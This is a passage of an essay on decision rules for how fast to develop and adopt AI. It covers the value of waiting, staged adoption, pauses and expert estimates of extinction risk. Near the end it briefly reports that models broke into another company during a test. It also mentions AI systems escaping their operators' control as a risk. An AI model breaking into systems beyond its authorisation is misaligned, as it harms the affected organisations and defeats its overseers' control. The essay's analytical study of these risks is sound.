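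Opponents can answer that delay also happens without consent. A patient who would have lived if a new medicine had arrived sooner never agreed to wait for it. If each person could veto both a launch and a delay, no option would be permissible. Sunstein found the same paralysis in the strong precautionary principle.

Häggström's side can reply that exposing people to a new danger needs more justification than failing to rescue them from an old one. Most people accept this distinction in ordinary life. A passenger may refuse the jump even if another passenger is late for an important appointment. The distinction is less convincing when a government forbids others from offering a cure, since the government is then preventing a rescue. It also matters less under majority rule than under individual vetoes, because voters can compare the expected deaths from a launch with those from a delay.

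Future people can't vote, and their interests may differ from those of living voters, who have more to gain from a cure for ageing. A majority might also outvote a large cautious minority, which Buchak's principle would forbid. Neither problem justifies a company deciding alone, because its managers don't represent future people or the cautious minority either.

Surveys are a poor substitute for such a vote, but they could show what risk people think they would accept. AIPI (2026), which polled 1,007 likely American voters on AI regulation in June, notes that researchers have rarely measured the public's preferences against the trade-offs involved. Asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is doesn't measure those preferences. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause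 human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't consider AI a top issue.

The title suggests that these voters don't care, but they may also think that politicians can't do anything about the risk, or worry more about this month's rent. Some may have meant "likely" loosely. None of these explanations would mean that they accept the risk in return for the benefits. To find out whether they do, a survey would have to state the chance of catastrophe, the benefit and the length of delay, and ask people to choose. It should also ask in several ways, since the method of asking can change the answers, as it did in the prospect theory experiments.

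## Whether waiting is safe and whether mistakes can be undone

Pollsters who asked people to weigh a chance of catastrophe against a length of delay would have to tell them how much harm the delay does. In the running example, delay does no harm because Hold yields 0. If Hold instead yields −30, as in the earlier case of the uncured disease, maximin switches from Hold to Gradual. Gradual also does better than Hold in all four scenarios, so the society can reject Hold without estimating probabilities or deciding how cautious to be. Minimax regret switches from Gradual to Fast, as it did when the society removed Hold from its options.

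Two people with the same attitude to risk can disagree about AI because one thinks the status quo is safe and the other doesn't. They can also disagree about whether a society could reverse a bad start.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when a society should put off a step it can't undo, such as building on wild land. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to companies that must pay for a factory before they know what its products will sell for.

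Suppose a launch yields −100 or 150 with equal chance, and nobody can reverse it. The society could launch now, or it could wait one period, find out which result it would get, and launch only if the result is good. It values next period's results at 0.9 of today's, so

launch now = 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 25;

wait, then decide = 0.9 × 0.5 × 150 = 67.5.

Waiting is better by 42.5. It avoids an expected loss of 50 and gives up 7.5 by delaying the gain. The society should wait unless other losses from waiting exceed 42.5. This holds even if the society is not averse to risk, since both figures are averages.

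With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of the bad result is above about 13%. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should therefore both wait, even though they disagree about launching today. The information doesn't have to be perfect. If a period of study would reveal a bad result only half the time, and never gave a false alarm, waiting would still be worth 45.

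Whether a mistake can be undone matters as much as how much is unknown. If the society could withdraw a bad launch before losing more than 15, it should launch at once, because it would lose less from a mistake than from the delay.

Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for what the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting. In the example it is 45, because waiting and then launching without learning anything would be worth only 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that this amount is never negative, but the overall advantage of waiting can be negative. If the chance of the bad result were only 5%, learning would still add 4.5 to the value of waiting, but launching now would be better by about 9, even though it can't be undone.

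Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that quasi-option value is equivalent to the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's work. The two differ slightly here because Dixit and Pindyck's version, which subtracts the loss from delay, is 42.5. But Fisher's practical point still holds, that the right to postpone a decision is worth something only if people learn while they wait. The prospect of learning favours holding back when the choice is all-or-nothing, but not always when a society can launch at any scale and the benefits aren't proportional to the scale.

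Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policies often require equipment that serves only one purpose and can't be converted if the policy turns out to be unnecessary. The value of waiting can therefore be a reason to delay an expensive safeguard as well as a launch.

### If only launching teaches

The example assumes that the society will learn the answer by waiting. If it can learn only by launching, waiting loses 2.5 and gains nothing. In any such case, Fisher and Hanemann ask whether going ahead is the only way to get the information, and how much of the project is needed to get it.

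Fisher and Hanemann's example of learning by going ahead is oil off the coast of California, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of rare plants whether or not anyone builds on the land. Fisher and Hanemann think environmental harms are usually more like the second case, where learning doesn't depend on going ahead.

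Depending on the answer to their second question, a trial can preserve much of the value of waiting. Suppose launching in a tenth of the country would reveal the result for the whole. The trial is worth 2.5 on average, and launching in the remaining nine tenths only after a good result adds 60.75, for a total of about 63. That is close to the 67.5 from waiting and far above the 25 from launching everywhere. If the trial had to cover half the country, the total would fall to about 46.

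*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies' adoption of AI and includes a pilot as a third choice besides deploying and waiting. A company that waits keeps its money and can buy more capable AI later, but it learns nothing about how its own organisation would use AI. A pilot lets the company learn this at a limited cost.

The arithmetic for a society is based on the assumption that a failed trial harms only the tenth of the country that took part. That is plausible for a hospital scheduling system, but not for an AI system that could escape its operators' control, because even the smallest informative trial might put everyone at risk.

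### Three models of learning about AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less. Society learns simply because time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should adopt when

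today's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being stuck,

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is how quickly a danger would show itself, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't go back.

They find that adoption should be gradual and should speed up as confidence grows. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, half of the sectors can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

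The argument that a better technology should spread more slowly depends partly on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's abilities. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the gain, faster growth speeds up adoption there instead.

The 40 years depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies are equal in the first year. Early adopters therefore have nothing to gain, and the equations imply no adoption for about 18 years. If the new technology started out 20% better, adoption should begin after about three years but would still take about 35 to finish, so the slow finish depends less on this assumption than the late start does. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out the possibility that people might learn from early use, which they say could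 justify experiments in a few sectors.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes exactly that assumption. In his model there are two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Nobody learns anything from an unused system. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harm of 2 if it is dangerous, and a discount factor of 0.9. The best levels of adoption in the first period are then:

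| Chance that AI is dangerous | If people can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All |
| 40% | All | 78% |
| 50% | All | 50% |
| 60% | All | None |
| 70% | None | None |

(These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's model. His January 2024 draft misprints two of the formulas.)

If the society can't learn whether AI is dangerous, it should adopt AI only if the chance of danger is below 50%. When adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning raises that limit to about 66%, because finding out is worth risking one bad period. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes optimists more careful and mild pessimists a little bolder. At a 52% chance of danger, for example, the society should adopt AI in just under half of the economy, but in none of it if it couldn't learn.

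Gans considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and study. He argues that laboratory tests miss some of them because the harm depends on how people respond. A test might show that generative AI makes it harder to mark students' work, but not whether students eventually learn more with a personal AI tutor. This is a good argument for releasing such systems early, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that would leave no second period.

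Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, but it takes more risk than society would because it escapes some of the harm or captures much of the gain. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result, whatever else the company may know, by capping how much the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The cap keeps a reckless company from growing faster than the regulator allows, while still letting a company slow down if it learns something alarming.

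Such a cap is also credible, because the regulator would still want to keep it later. But the regulator needs a probability that the technology is dangerous to set the cap, so the method guards against ignorance about the company but not about the technology.

All three models also require an estimate of the damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to make one before a disaster, in which one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters then assign losses and probabilities to them. American insurers already have to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The proposal would make the estimates more concrete, though not necessarily more accurate.

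### Losses from delay that nobody can undo

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a short delay loses little output when growth is fast, because most of the output lies far in the future. That reasoning doesn't apply to people who die in the meantime. About 62 million people die each year at today's rate. If AI would soon have saved even a few per cent of them, a year's delay would cause one of the largest irreversible losses in history. The delays Bostrom finds optimal are mostly short because he counts these deaths, and Sunstein criticizes precaution because people tend to overlook them.

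Suppose that, in the waiting example, each period of delay loses 60 if the technology is good, in lives it would have saved, and nothing if it is bad. The average loss is 30, which reduces the value of waiting one period to 37.5, still more than the 25 from launching immediately. If the answer takes two periods to arrive, waiting is worth less than 4, and the society should launch. The speed of learning therefore matters as much as the size of the danger.

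Delay can close off opportunities in other ways. If a country waits, a rival may launch first, leaving the country to bear the risk without having had a say in it. Its researchers may also move abroad.

Still, the two kinds of irreversible loss differ in how far a society can limit them after discovering its mistake. If it has waited too long, it can launch the next day and lose no more, although it can't bring back the people who died. It can't limit its loss in this way after launching something uncontrollable. This difference is a reason to accept a short delay when the danger is extinction or permanent loss of control. It doesn't justify ignoring the harm of a long delay, or holding back a medical tool that doctors could simply stop using.

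### Plans that can speed up as well as stop

People who can't tell whether waiting or launching is the greater danger can prepare for both. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave described adaptive policymaking, a method that Kwakkel, Walker and Vincent Marchau later developed for airports. Planners start with a basic plan and protect it with several kinds of action, including:

- mitigating actions, which reduce harms that the plan is almost certain to cause;
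- hedging actions, which guard against harms that it might cause;
- seizing actions, which take up opportunities that are almost certain to arise.

Planners decide in advance which measurements to watch and what values will make them act. They may correct or abandon the plan if a reading is bad, or expand it if a reading is good.

For a society that adopts AI in stages, retraining workers would be a mitigating action, and building the capacity to run more drug trials would be a seizing one. Gans suggests funding several different designs for AI systems even if one dominates the market, which would serve as a hedge. If the dominant design turns out to be harmful, regulators can switch to another. He cites research on nuclear power, where military priorities led the industry towards reactor designs that weren't the safest or the most efficient.

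The running example shows what such a plan could be worth. Suppose the society starts with Gradual, and the first stage produces a fifth of the final result. The society then learns which scenario it is in. It can stay with Gradual, or switch to Hold or Fast for the remaining four fifths if it has prepared to.

| Plan | Worst | Poor | Good | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with Gradual | −20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
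| Stop if the news is bad | −4 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 19 |
| Speed up if the news is good | −20 | 0 | 36 | 132 | 37 |
| Do either | −4 | 0 | 36 | 132 | 41 |

The complete plan's average result is twice that of Fast, and its worst result is only −4. Most of the improvement comes from being ready to speed up, since Gradual already limits the losses. A plan whose triggers can only slow the technology down would miss that gain.

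The main danger is that the society mistakes the Worst scenario for a good one and switches to Fast, in which case it would lose 84. The opposite mistake, stopping in the Best scenario, would leave it with 12 instead of 132. That is a larger sacrifice, but the society could reverse it later by starting again. If it really can start again, it should therefore ask for stronger evidence before speeding up than before stopping.

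### Stopping and starting again

Many plans that look flexible are not. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series of decisions is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss in the meantime, and a genuine choice to make when the time comes. A pause that nobody can enforce fails the first condition, and a pause with no agreed test for ending it nearly fails the third.

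Biologists have paused potentially dangerous research and later resumed it. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could go ahead under containment rules matched to the danger. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed funding again after setting up a review process. These cases show that a pause doesn't have to become a ban. But the researchers depended on a few public funders and weren't racing to sell a product.

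AI developers have stronger reasons to continue. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. For the same reason, a company that pauses alone bears the losses from the delay while everyone shares the added safety, so voluntary pauses will tend to be too short. The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid this problem with its open letter of March 2023. As Gans reports, the institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. No general pause followed.

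Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, judge that the letter now seems premature, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing. This is weaker evidence than it appears. In their own model, side effects can take time to become visible, so such a judgment can go out of date quickly. A good result also doesn't show that the gamble was wise when people took it. In the waiting example, waiting is the better choice even though half of all immediate launches turn out well. The episode does suggest that people learned much about these systems by building and using them, as Gans assumes.

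### Observations that would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about facts that people could collect. Before each release, developers could publish the harms they expect from their tests, and outsiders could check a year later which harms had occurred. If developers had foreseen nearly all of them through testing, the case for waiting and testing would be strong. If most had appeared only in use, developers would learn more from small early releases than from delay. Researchers could also record how much informed estimates of the danger shift over a year in which no more capable system appears. If the estimates hardly shift, waiting isn't producing the information that makes it valuable.

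Practice withdrawals would show whether people can undo a release. A hospital or a bank could switch off an AI system for a week and measure what stopped working, and a developer could count how many copies it was unable to reach. Researchers could evaluate pauses by comparing the conditions a developer set beforehand for stopping and resuming with what it then did. It is evidence that pausing works if the developer resumes when the promised safeguard is in place, and evidence against if it resumes because a competitor has released a new model.

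The harm from waiting also needs to be measured. If AI systems already in use were reducing death rates in clinical trials, nobody could dismiss the lives lost to each year of delay as speculation. If the medical gains were still only predicted, delay would seem much less harmful.

None of these observations would directly show how likely the worst outcomes are, because nobody can study an extinction afterwards. People can observe only lesser failures and near misses, and would have to judge how closely these resemble the catastrophe they fear.

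## Whether the probabilities can bear the weight

Even a society that knew exactly what delay would do, and which mistakes it could undo, would have to decide how likely the Worst scenario is. In the running example, three rules give these choices as that probability changes and the other three scenarios stay equally likely:

| Rule | Fast | Gradual | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Below 29% | 29% to 57% | Above 57% |
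| Mean minus half the semi-deviation | Below 13% | 13% to 37% | Above 37% |
| Mean minus the whole semi-deviation | Below 3% | 3% to 17% | Above 17% |

With half the semi-deviation subtracted, Fast scores 16.8 and Gradual 13.0 if the disputed probability is 10%. If it is 40%, Gradual scores −1.0 and Fast −34.4, both below Hold's 0. Members of the society could therefore agree completely on how much they mind shortfalls and still rank all three options differently. The disputed probability then determines how cautious to be, which the semi-deviation was meant to settle.

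The probability of the Best scenario matters just as much. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, Fast has the highest expected utility when the probability of the Best scenario is above about 21%, and Gradual has the highest at any lower probability above zero.

### What experts expect of AI

AI researchers have estimated the probability of both extremes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In 2023 the median was 10% for "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% for "extremely bad", such as extinction. In 2016 the medians were 20% and 5%.

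In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good result and an extremely bad one. Among those who thought good results more likely than bad ones, 48% put at least 5% on an extremely bad result, and 59% of the pessimists put at least 5% on an extremely good one.

AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, conducted a fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results. The table compares them with earlier answers that Grace and colleagues report, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events over months or a few years.

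| People asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, among 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk, 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| AI researchers, in a survey of 1,580, December 2024 | The same | 10% |

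Some of the differences come from who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. That audience was probably more worried than most people. In the December 2024 survey, only a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

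The definition of a bad outcome matters too, because estimates that use a broad definition should not be grouped with probabilities of extinction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a chance of about one in three that advanced machine intelligence turns out "bad" or "extremely bad", which covers far more than extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2025 study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe.

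Fewer surveys ask about AI's benefits than about its risks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Of these, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. These figures are shares of researchers, not probabilities, since a researcher who expects a good result may still think there is a 20% chance of disaster.

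Individual estimates range much more widely than the medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. Three mathematics professors answered 60% to 80%, some respondents thought the risk was low, and others said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

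Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes such a spread as proof that the field can't agree on anything. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, half at or below 10%, and three quarters at or below 25%. How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision rule. If the Worst scenario had any of these three probabilities, an expected utility maximiser would choose Fast. A society that subtracted the whole semi-deviation would choose Fast at 1%, Gradual at 10% and Hold at 25%. (The utilities are invented, so this says nothing about how fast to develop AI.)

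People who accept the same survey still have to decide how to summarise it. The median answer in December 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Under the rule that subtracts half the semi-deviation, using the median favours Fast and using the mean favours Gradual. An expected utility maximiser who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. Someone who suspects that the highest answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median.

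### How far to trust the answers

Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the evidence on accuracy is indirect. According to Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, Grace and colleagues don't consider AI researchers expert forecasters, but found that their 2016 survey did a "fairly good job" of predicting technical milestones. Émile Torres, a critic quoted there, thinks many AI experts have a poor record. Even a good record on milestones would be limited evidence, because predicting when a machine can write a hit song differs from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

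The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation is made of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by differences in meaning alone. If a change of wording can move a date by half a century, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of extinction risk may mean very little.

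A similar oddity appears in the extinction questions. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the same outcome caused by people's *inability to control* AI, and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so a gap this small could be chance, but it gives no reason to think that researchers have a precise number in mind.

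Waiting will do little to show which forecasters are right, because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence. If humanity survives the century, that will favour a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% over one who put it at 10% by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1, since both thought survival likely.

Most surveys also measure the wrong probability for this decision. The society needs the probability of the Worst scenario *if it chooses Fast*, but respondents usually estimate how likely a catastrophe is without being told to assume any particular government policy. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that some optimists may expect regulation to prevent the disaster, in which case their low estimates would be a poor argument against regulating. The Harvard question specified "unimpeded" progress, so it comes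 closer to the probability the society needs, but its audience was too unusual for the answers to be of much use.

IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. In the same interview, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. These statements are consistent if the 10% means only that the risk is far from negligible. The figure is a much weaker basis for choosing between two policies that break even at 8% and 12% than for concluding that the risk deserves attention.

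### Outcomes without a limit

The outcomes so far have ranged from −100 to 150. If outcomes have no limit, very small probabilities can determine the decision. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a version of this for losses, which he called the dismal theorem. He considered a society that has to estimate, from limited data, how widely its future consumption might vary. Even if consumption growth really follows a bell curve, uncertainty about the width of that curve gives the society's forecast fatter tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Under common utility functions, an extra unit of consumption also becomes worth more and more as consumption approaches zero. With any finite amount of data, the value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, and the society should sacrifice almost everything today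 to secure it.

In a simpler case, suppose consumption falls to a half with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, to an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on. With a curvature of 2, utility can be written as −1/consumption, which gives −2, −4, −8 and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds −1 to the average utility, so the average is negative infinity.

Weitzman's society gives up nearly everything to avoid a remote disaster, and unlimited gains cause the same trouble. If Fast offered a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, its expected utility would be infinite. It would still be infinite if the society had only a 1% chance of playing this game and a 99% chance of collapse, so the society would risk nearly everything for a small chance of a huge gain.

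The usual remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, but then the decision depends on where the limit is set. Suppose Fast has a one-in-a-million chance of something far worse than collapse. If the lowest possible utility is −1 million, this lowers Fast's average by about 1. If it is −1 billion, it lowers the average by about 1,000, which outweighs everything else in the table. No experiment can measure the right limit, so setting it requires a judgment about values.

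If gains and losses are both unlimited, the expected value may not exist. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with the Pasadena game, in which gains and losses alternate, growing larger and less likely. Multiplying each outcome by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. These numbers add up to about 0.69 in that order, but to about 0.35 if two losses follow each gain. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

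Wilkinson argues that the future of humanity is like this for anyone who counts all lives equally, whenever they occur, and simply adds up their value. His argument has four steps:

1. People may eventually spread out into settlements too far apart for one disaster to reach them all.
2. Each settlement may be at least as likely to found another as to die out, so the total number of lives could be enormous.
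3. Those lives could be good or miserable on average.
4. Nobody can rule this picture out, so it deserves some probability, and any probability at all is enough to leave the whole future without an expected value.

In his simplified version, the chance that the future exceeds a given size halves each time that size quadruples. Bigger futures, both good and bad, therefore add more to the average than smaller ones, without limit. Expected value theory then can't rank any two options, not even two breakfast cereals when the choice between them has no effect on the future.

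One response is to use a utility function that flattens out for very large gains and losses. Someone with such a function is cautious about enormous gains but willing to gamble when facing enormous losses, so this approach doesn't support extra caution about catastrophe. Wilkinson also dislikes letting a mathematical difficulty determine people's attitude to risk.

He proposes instead to cut an equal probability from each end of the distribution, average what remains, and take the limit as the cuts shrink. If good and bad futures are exactly balanced, the average settles at zero. But if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones of the same size, the average grows without limit, and a small reduction in extinction risk outweighs any finite sacrifice. If bad futures are slightly more likely, the opposite follows. The choice then depends on a slight imbalance in the very distant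 future, which is about the hardest probability to estimate reliably. A society can avoid this by limiting utility, by discounting the future, or by counting only people now alive, as Bostrom does, but each option gives up something Wilkinson's longtermist readers care about.

### Naming a probability or refusing to

Followers of Savage would say that people who refuse to name a probability still imply one by what they choose. An expected utility maximiser who chose Hold over Gradual would have to give the Worst scenario a probability above 57%. If the society's members find that figure absurd, they have a reason to reconsider their choice. A stated number is also easier to criticise and correct than a vague appeal to caution.

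This is good advice, but we can infer a probability from a choice only if we know the decision rule behind it. The society chooses Gradual when its probability is between 29% and 57% if it maximizes expected utility, but between 3% and 17% if it subtracts the whole semi-deviation.

Bayesians represent beliefs by probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, and they apply the same approach when they are unsure of the probability itself. Suppose the society thinks the Worst scenario has a probability of either 1% or 39%, and finds both equally believable. For a single choice made now, it should act as if the probability were 20% and choose Fast. The uncertainty still matters, because at 39% Gradual would be better. Learning which probability is correct before choosing would raise expected utility from 28 to about 33.

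Opponents object that the 20% hides how little evidence supports it. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes the assumption that probability distributions can express uncertainty as strong and sometimes controversial. Psychologists have often tested people's reasoning against this assumption using urns and cards, where the probabilities are known, but critics doubt that real problems are so well defined. Carpenter and colleagues add that people can't assign probabilities to harms they haven't thought of. If the table omits a fifth scenario, the probabilities of the other four shouldn't add up to 1, however carefully the society estimates them.

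These critics might prefer a set of distributions, but people would then disagree about where the set's limits should be. Maxmin expected utility selected Gradual with the earlier range of 10% to 40%, but it selects Fast with a range of 1% to 25%, which covers the middle half of AI researchers' estimates. Over that range, Fast's lowest expected value is 20 and Gradual's is 15. Info-gap theory and maximin also rely on judgments of likelihood, though much less precise ones.

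A reasonable response is to estimate probabilities only as precisely as the decision requires. The emergency stop for Fast improves the worst result by 60 and lowers the best by 5. It raises expected utility whenever the Worst scenario has a probability above about 3%, so someone who puts that probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% can both vote for the stop.

### Pricing imagined disasters

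The most detailed attempt to produce the missing numbers for AI is *Dark Speculation*, the proposal by Carpenter and colleagues to combine stories about disasters with insurance underwriting. It divides harmful events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has. An agency repeats the following steps:

1. Write a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who acts, where, and what could have stopped it.
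2. Send it to underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Add the results to the estimates for other imagined events and for those that have already occurred.
4. Publish the account and the revised total, then write another.

The expected yearly loss from each kind of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average size. If underwriters expect a $100 billion disaster once in 50 years, it adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who works without disaster scenarios and has only a one-in-four chance of thinking of that disaster would leave out an average of $1.5 billion of that yearly amount.

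Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Their scepticism matters because extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, since more things have to happen. The separation could therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

The proposal's main precedent, the Atlanta car-bomb exercise, is weaker than it looks, because insurers are asked to assume the bomb goes off. The exercise shows that underwriters can estimate the size of an imagined loss, not that they can estimate its probability, which is the number in dispute. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging damage average out to zero. If they all share a bias, more rounds won't remove it, because they can't check their estimates against an event that never happens. The model further assumes that the average loss is finite,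 which excludes the kind of tail on which Weitzman's theorem depends.

Carpenter and colleagues leave AI's net benefits out of their analysis, and the sudden events in their model are all losses, though the mathematics could easily include sudden gains. A breakthrough worth $150 billion that came once in 30 years would add $5 billion a year, or $3 billion after subtracting the disaster above. One group could describe a new class of antibiotics, and health economists could estimate how likely it is and how many lives it would save.

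This would be harder for gains than for losses, for two reasons. Many benefits arrive gradually, as economic growth does, and the model puts gradual change into a background trend that neither writers nor underwriters revise. Insurers also lose money when they underestimate a disaster, while few people lose money when they overestimate a benefit. Investors in drug companies come closest to the insurers' position, because they lose money when a promised medicine fails. Without people who have money at stake in this way, the estimates of gains could become promotional.

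If society isn't neutral about risk, contrary to the model's assumption, a single expected loss would also be of limited use. Calculating a semi-deviation or the average of the worst outcomes requires the whole distribution of gains and losses.

### Evidence that would narrow the range

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for measurable predictions about AI and checks them over time, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of an article by the news agency. It asks about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a forecast nobody can usefully score. But forecasters could also predict smaller failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. Forecasts of how many such break-ins will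 happen over the next year can be checked when the year ends.

If the people who predict such incidents best also agree about the larger risks, their estimates would deserve more weight than a median of everyone's. If they remain as divided as everyone else, a society would have good reason to treat the probability as a wide range. Researchers could similarly test the underwriters by giving the same account to several independent teams and comparing their estimates. A difference of a factor of two would be acceptable for many decisions, but a factor of a hundred would show that the process adds little to the stories.

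Surveys could also ask for the probabilities that the decision requires. Respondents would estimate the chances of very good and very bad results if governments let developers proceed at full speed, if they require adoption in stages, and if they stop it. The same people should answer reworded questions some weeks later. If most of them stay on the same side of the break-even point both times, the society can use their answers even if the exact percentages change.
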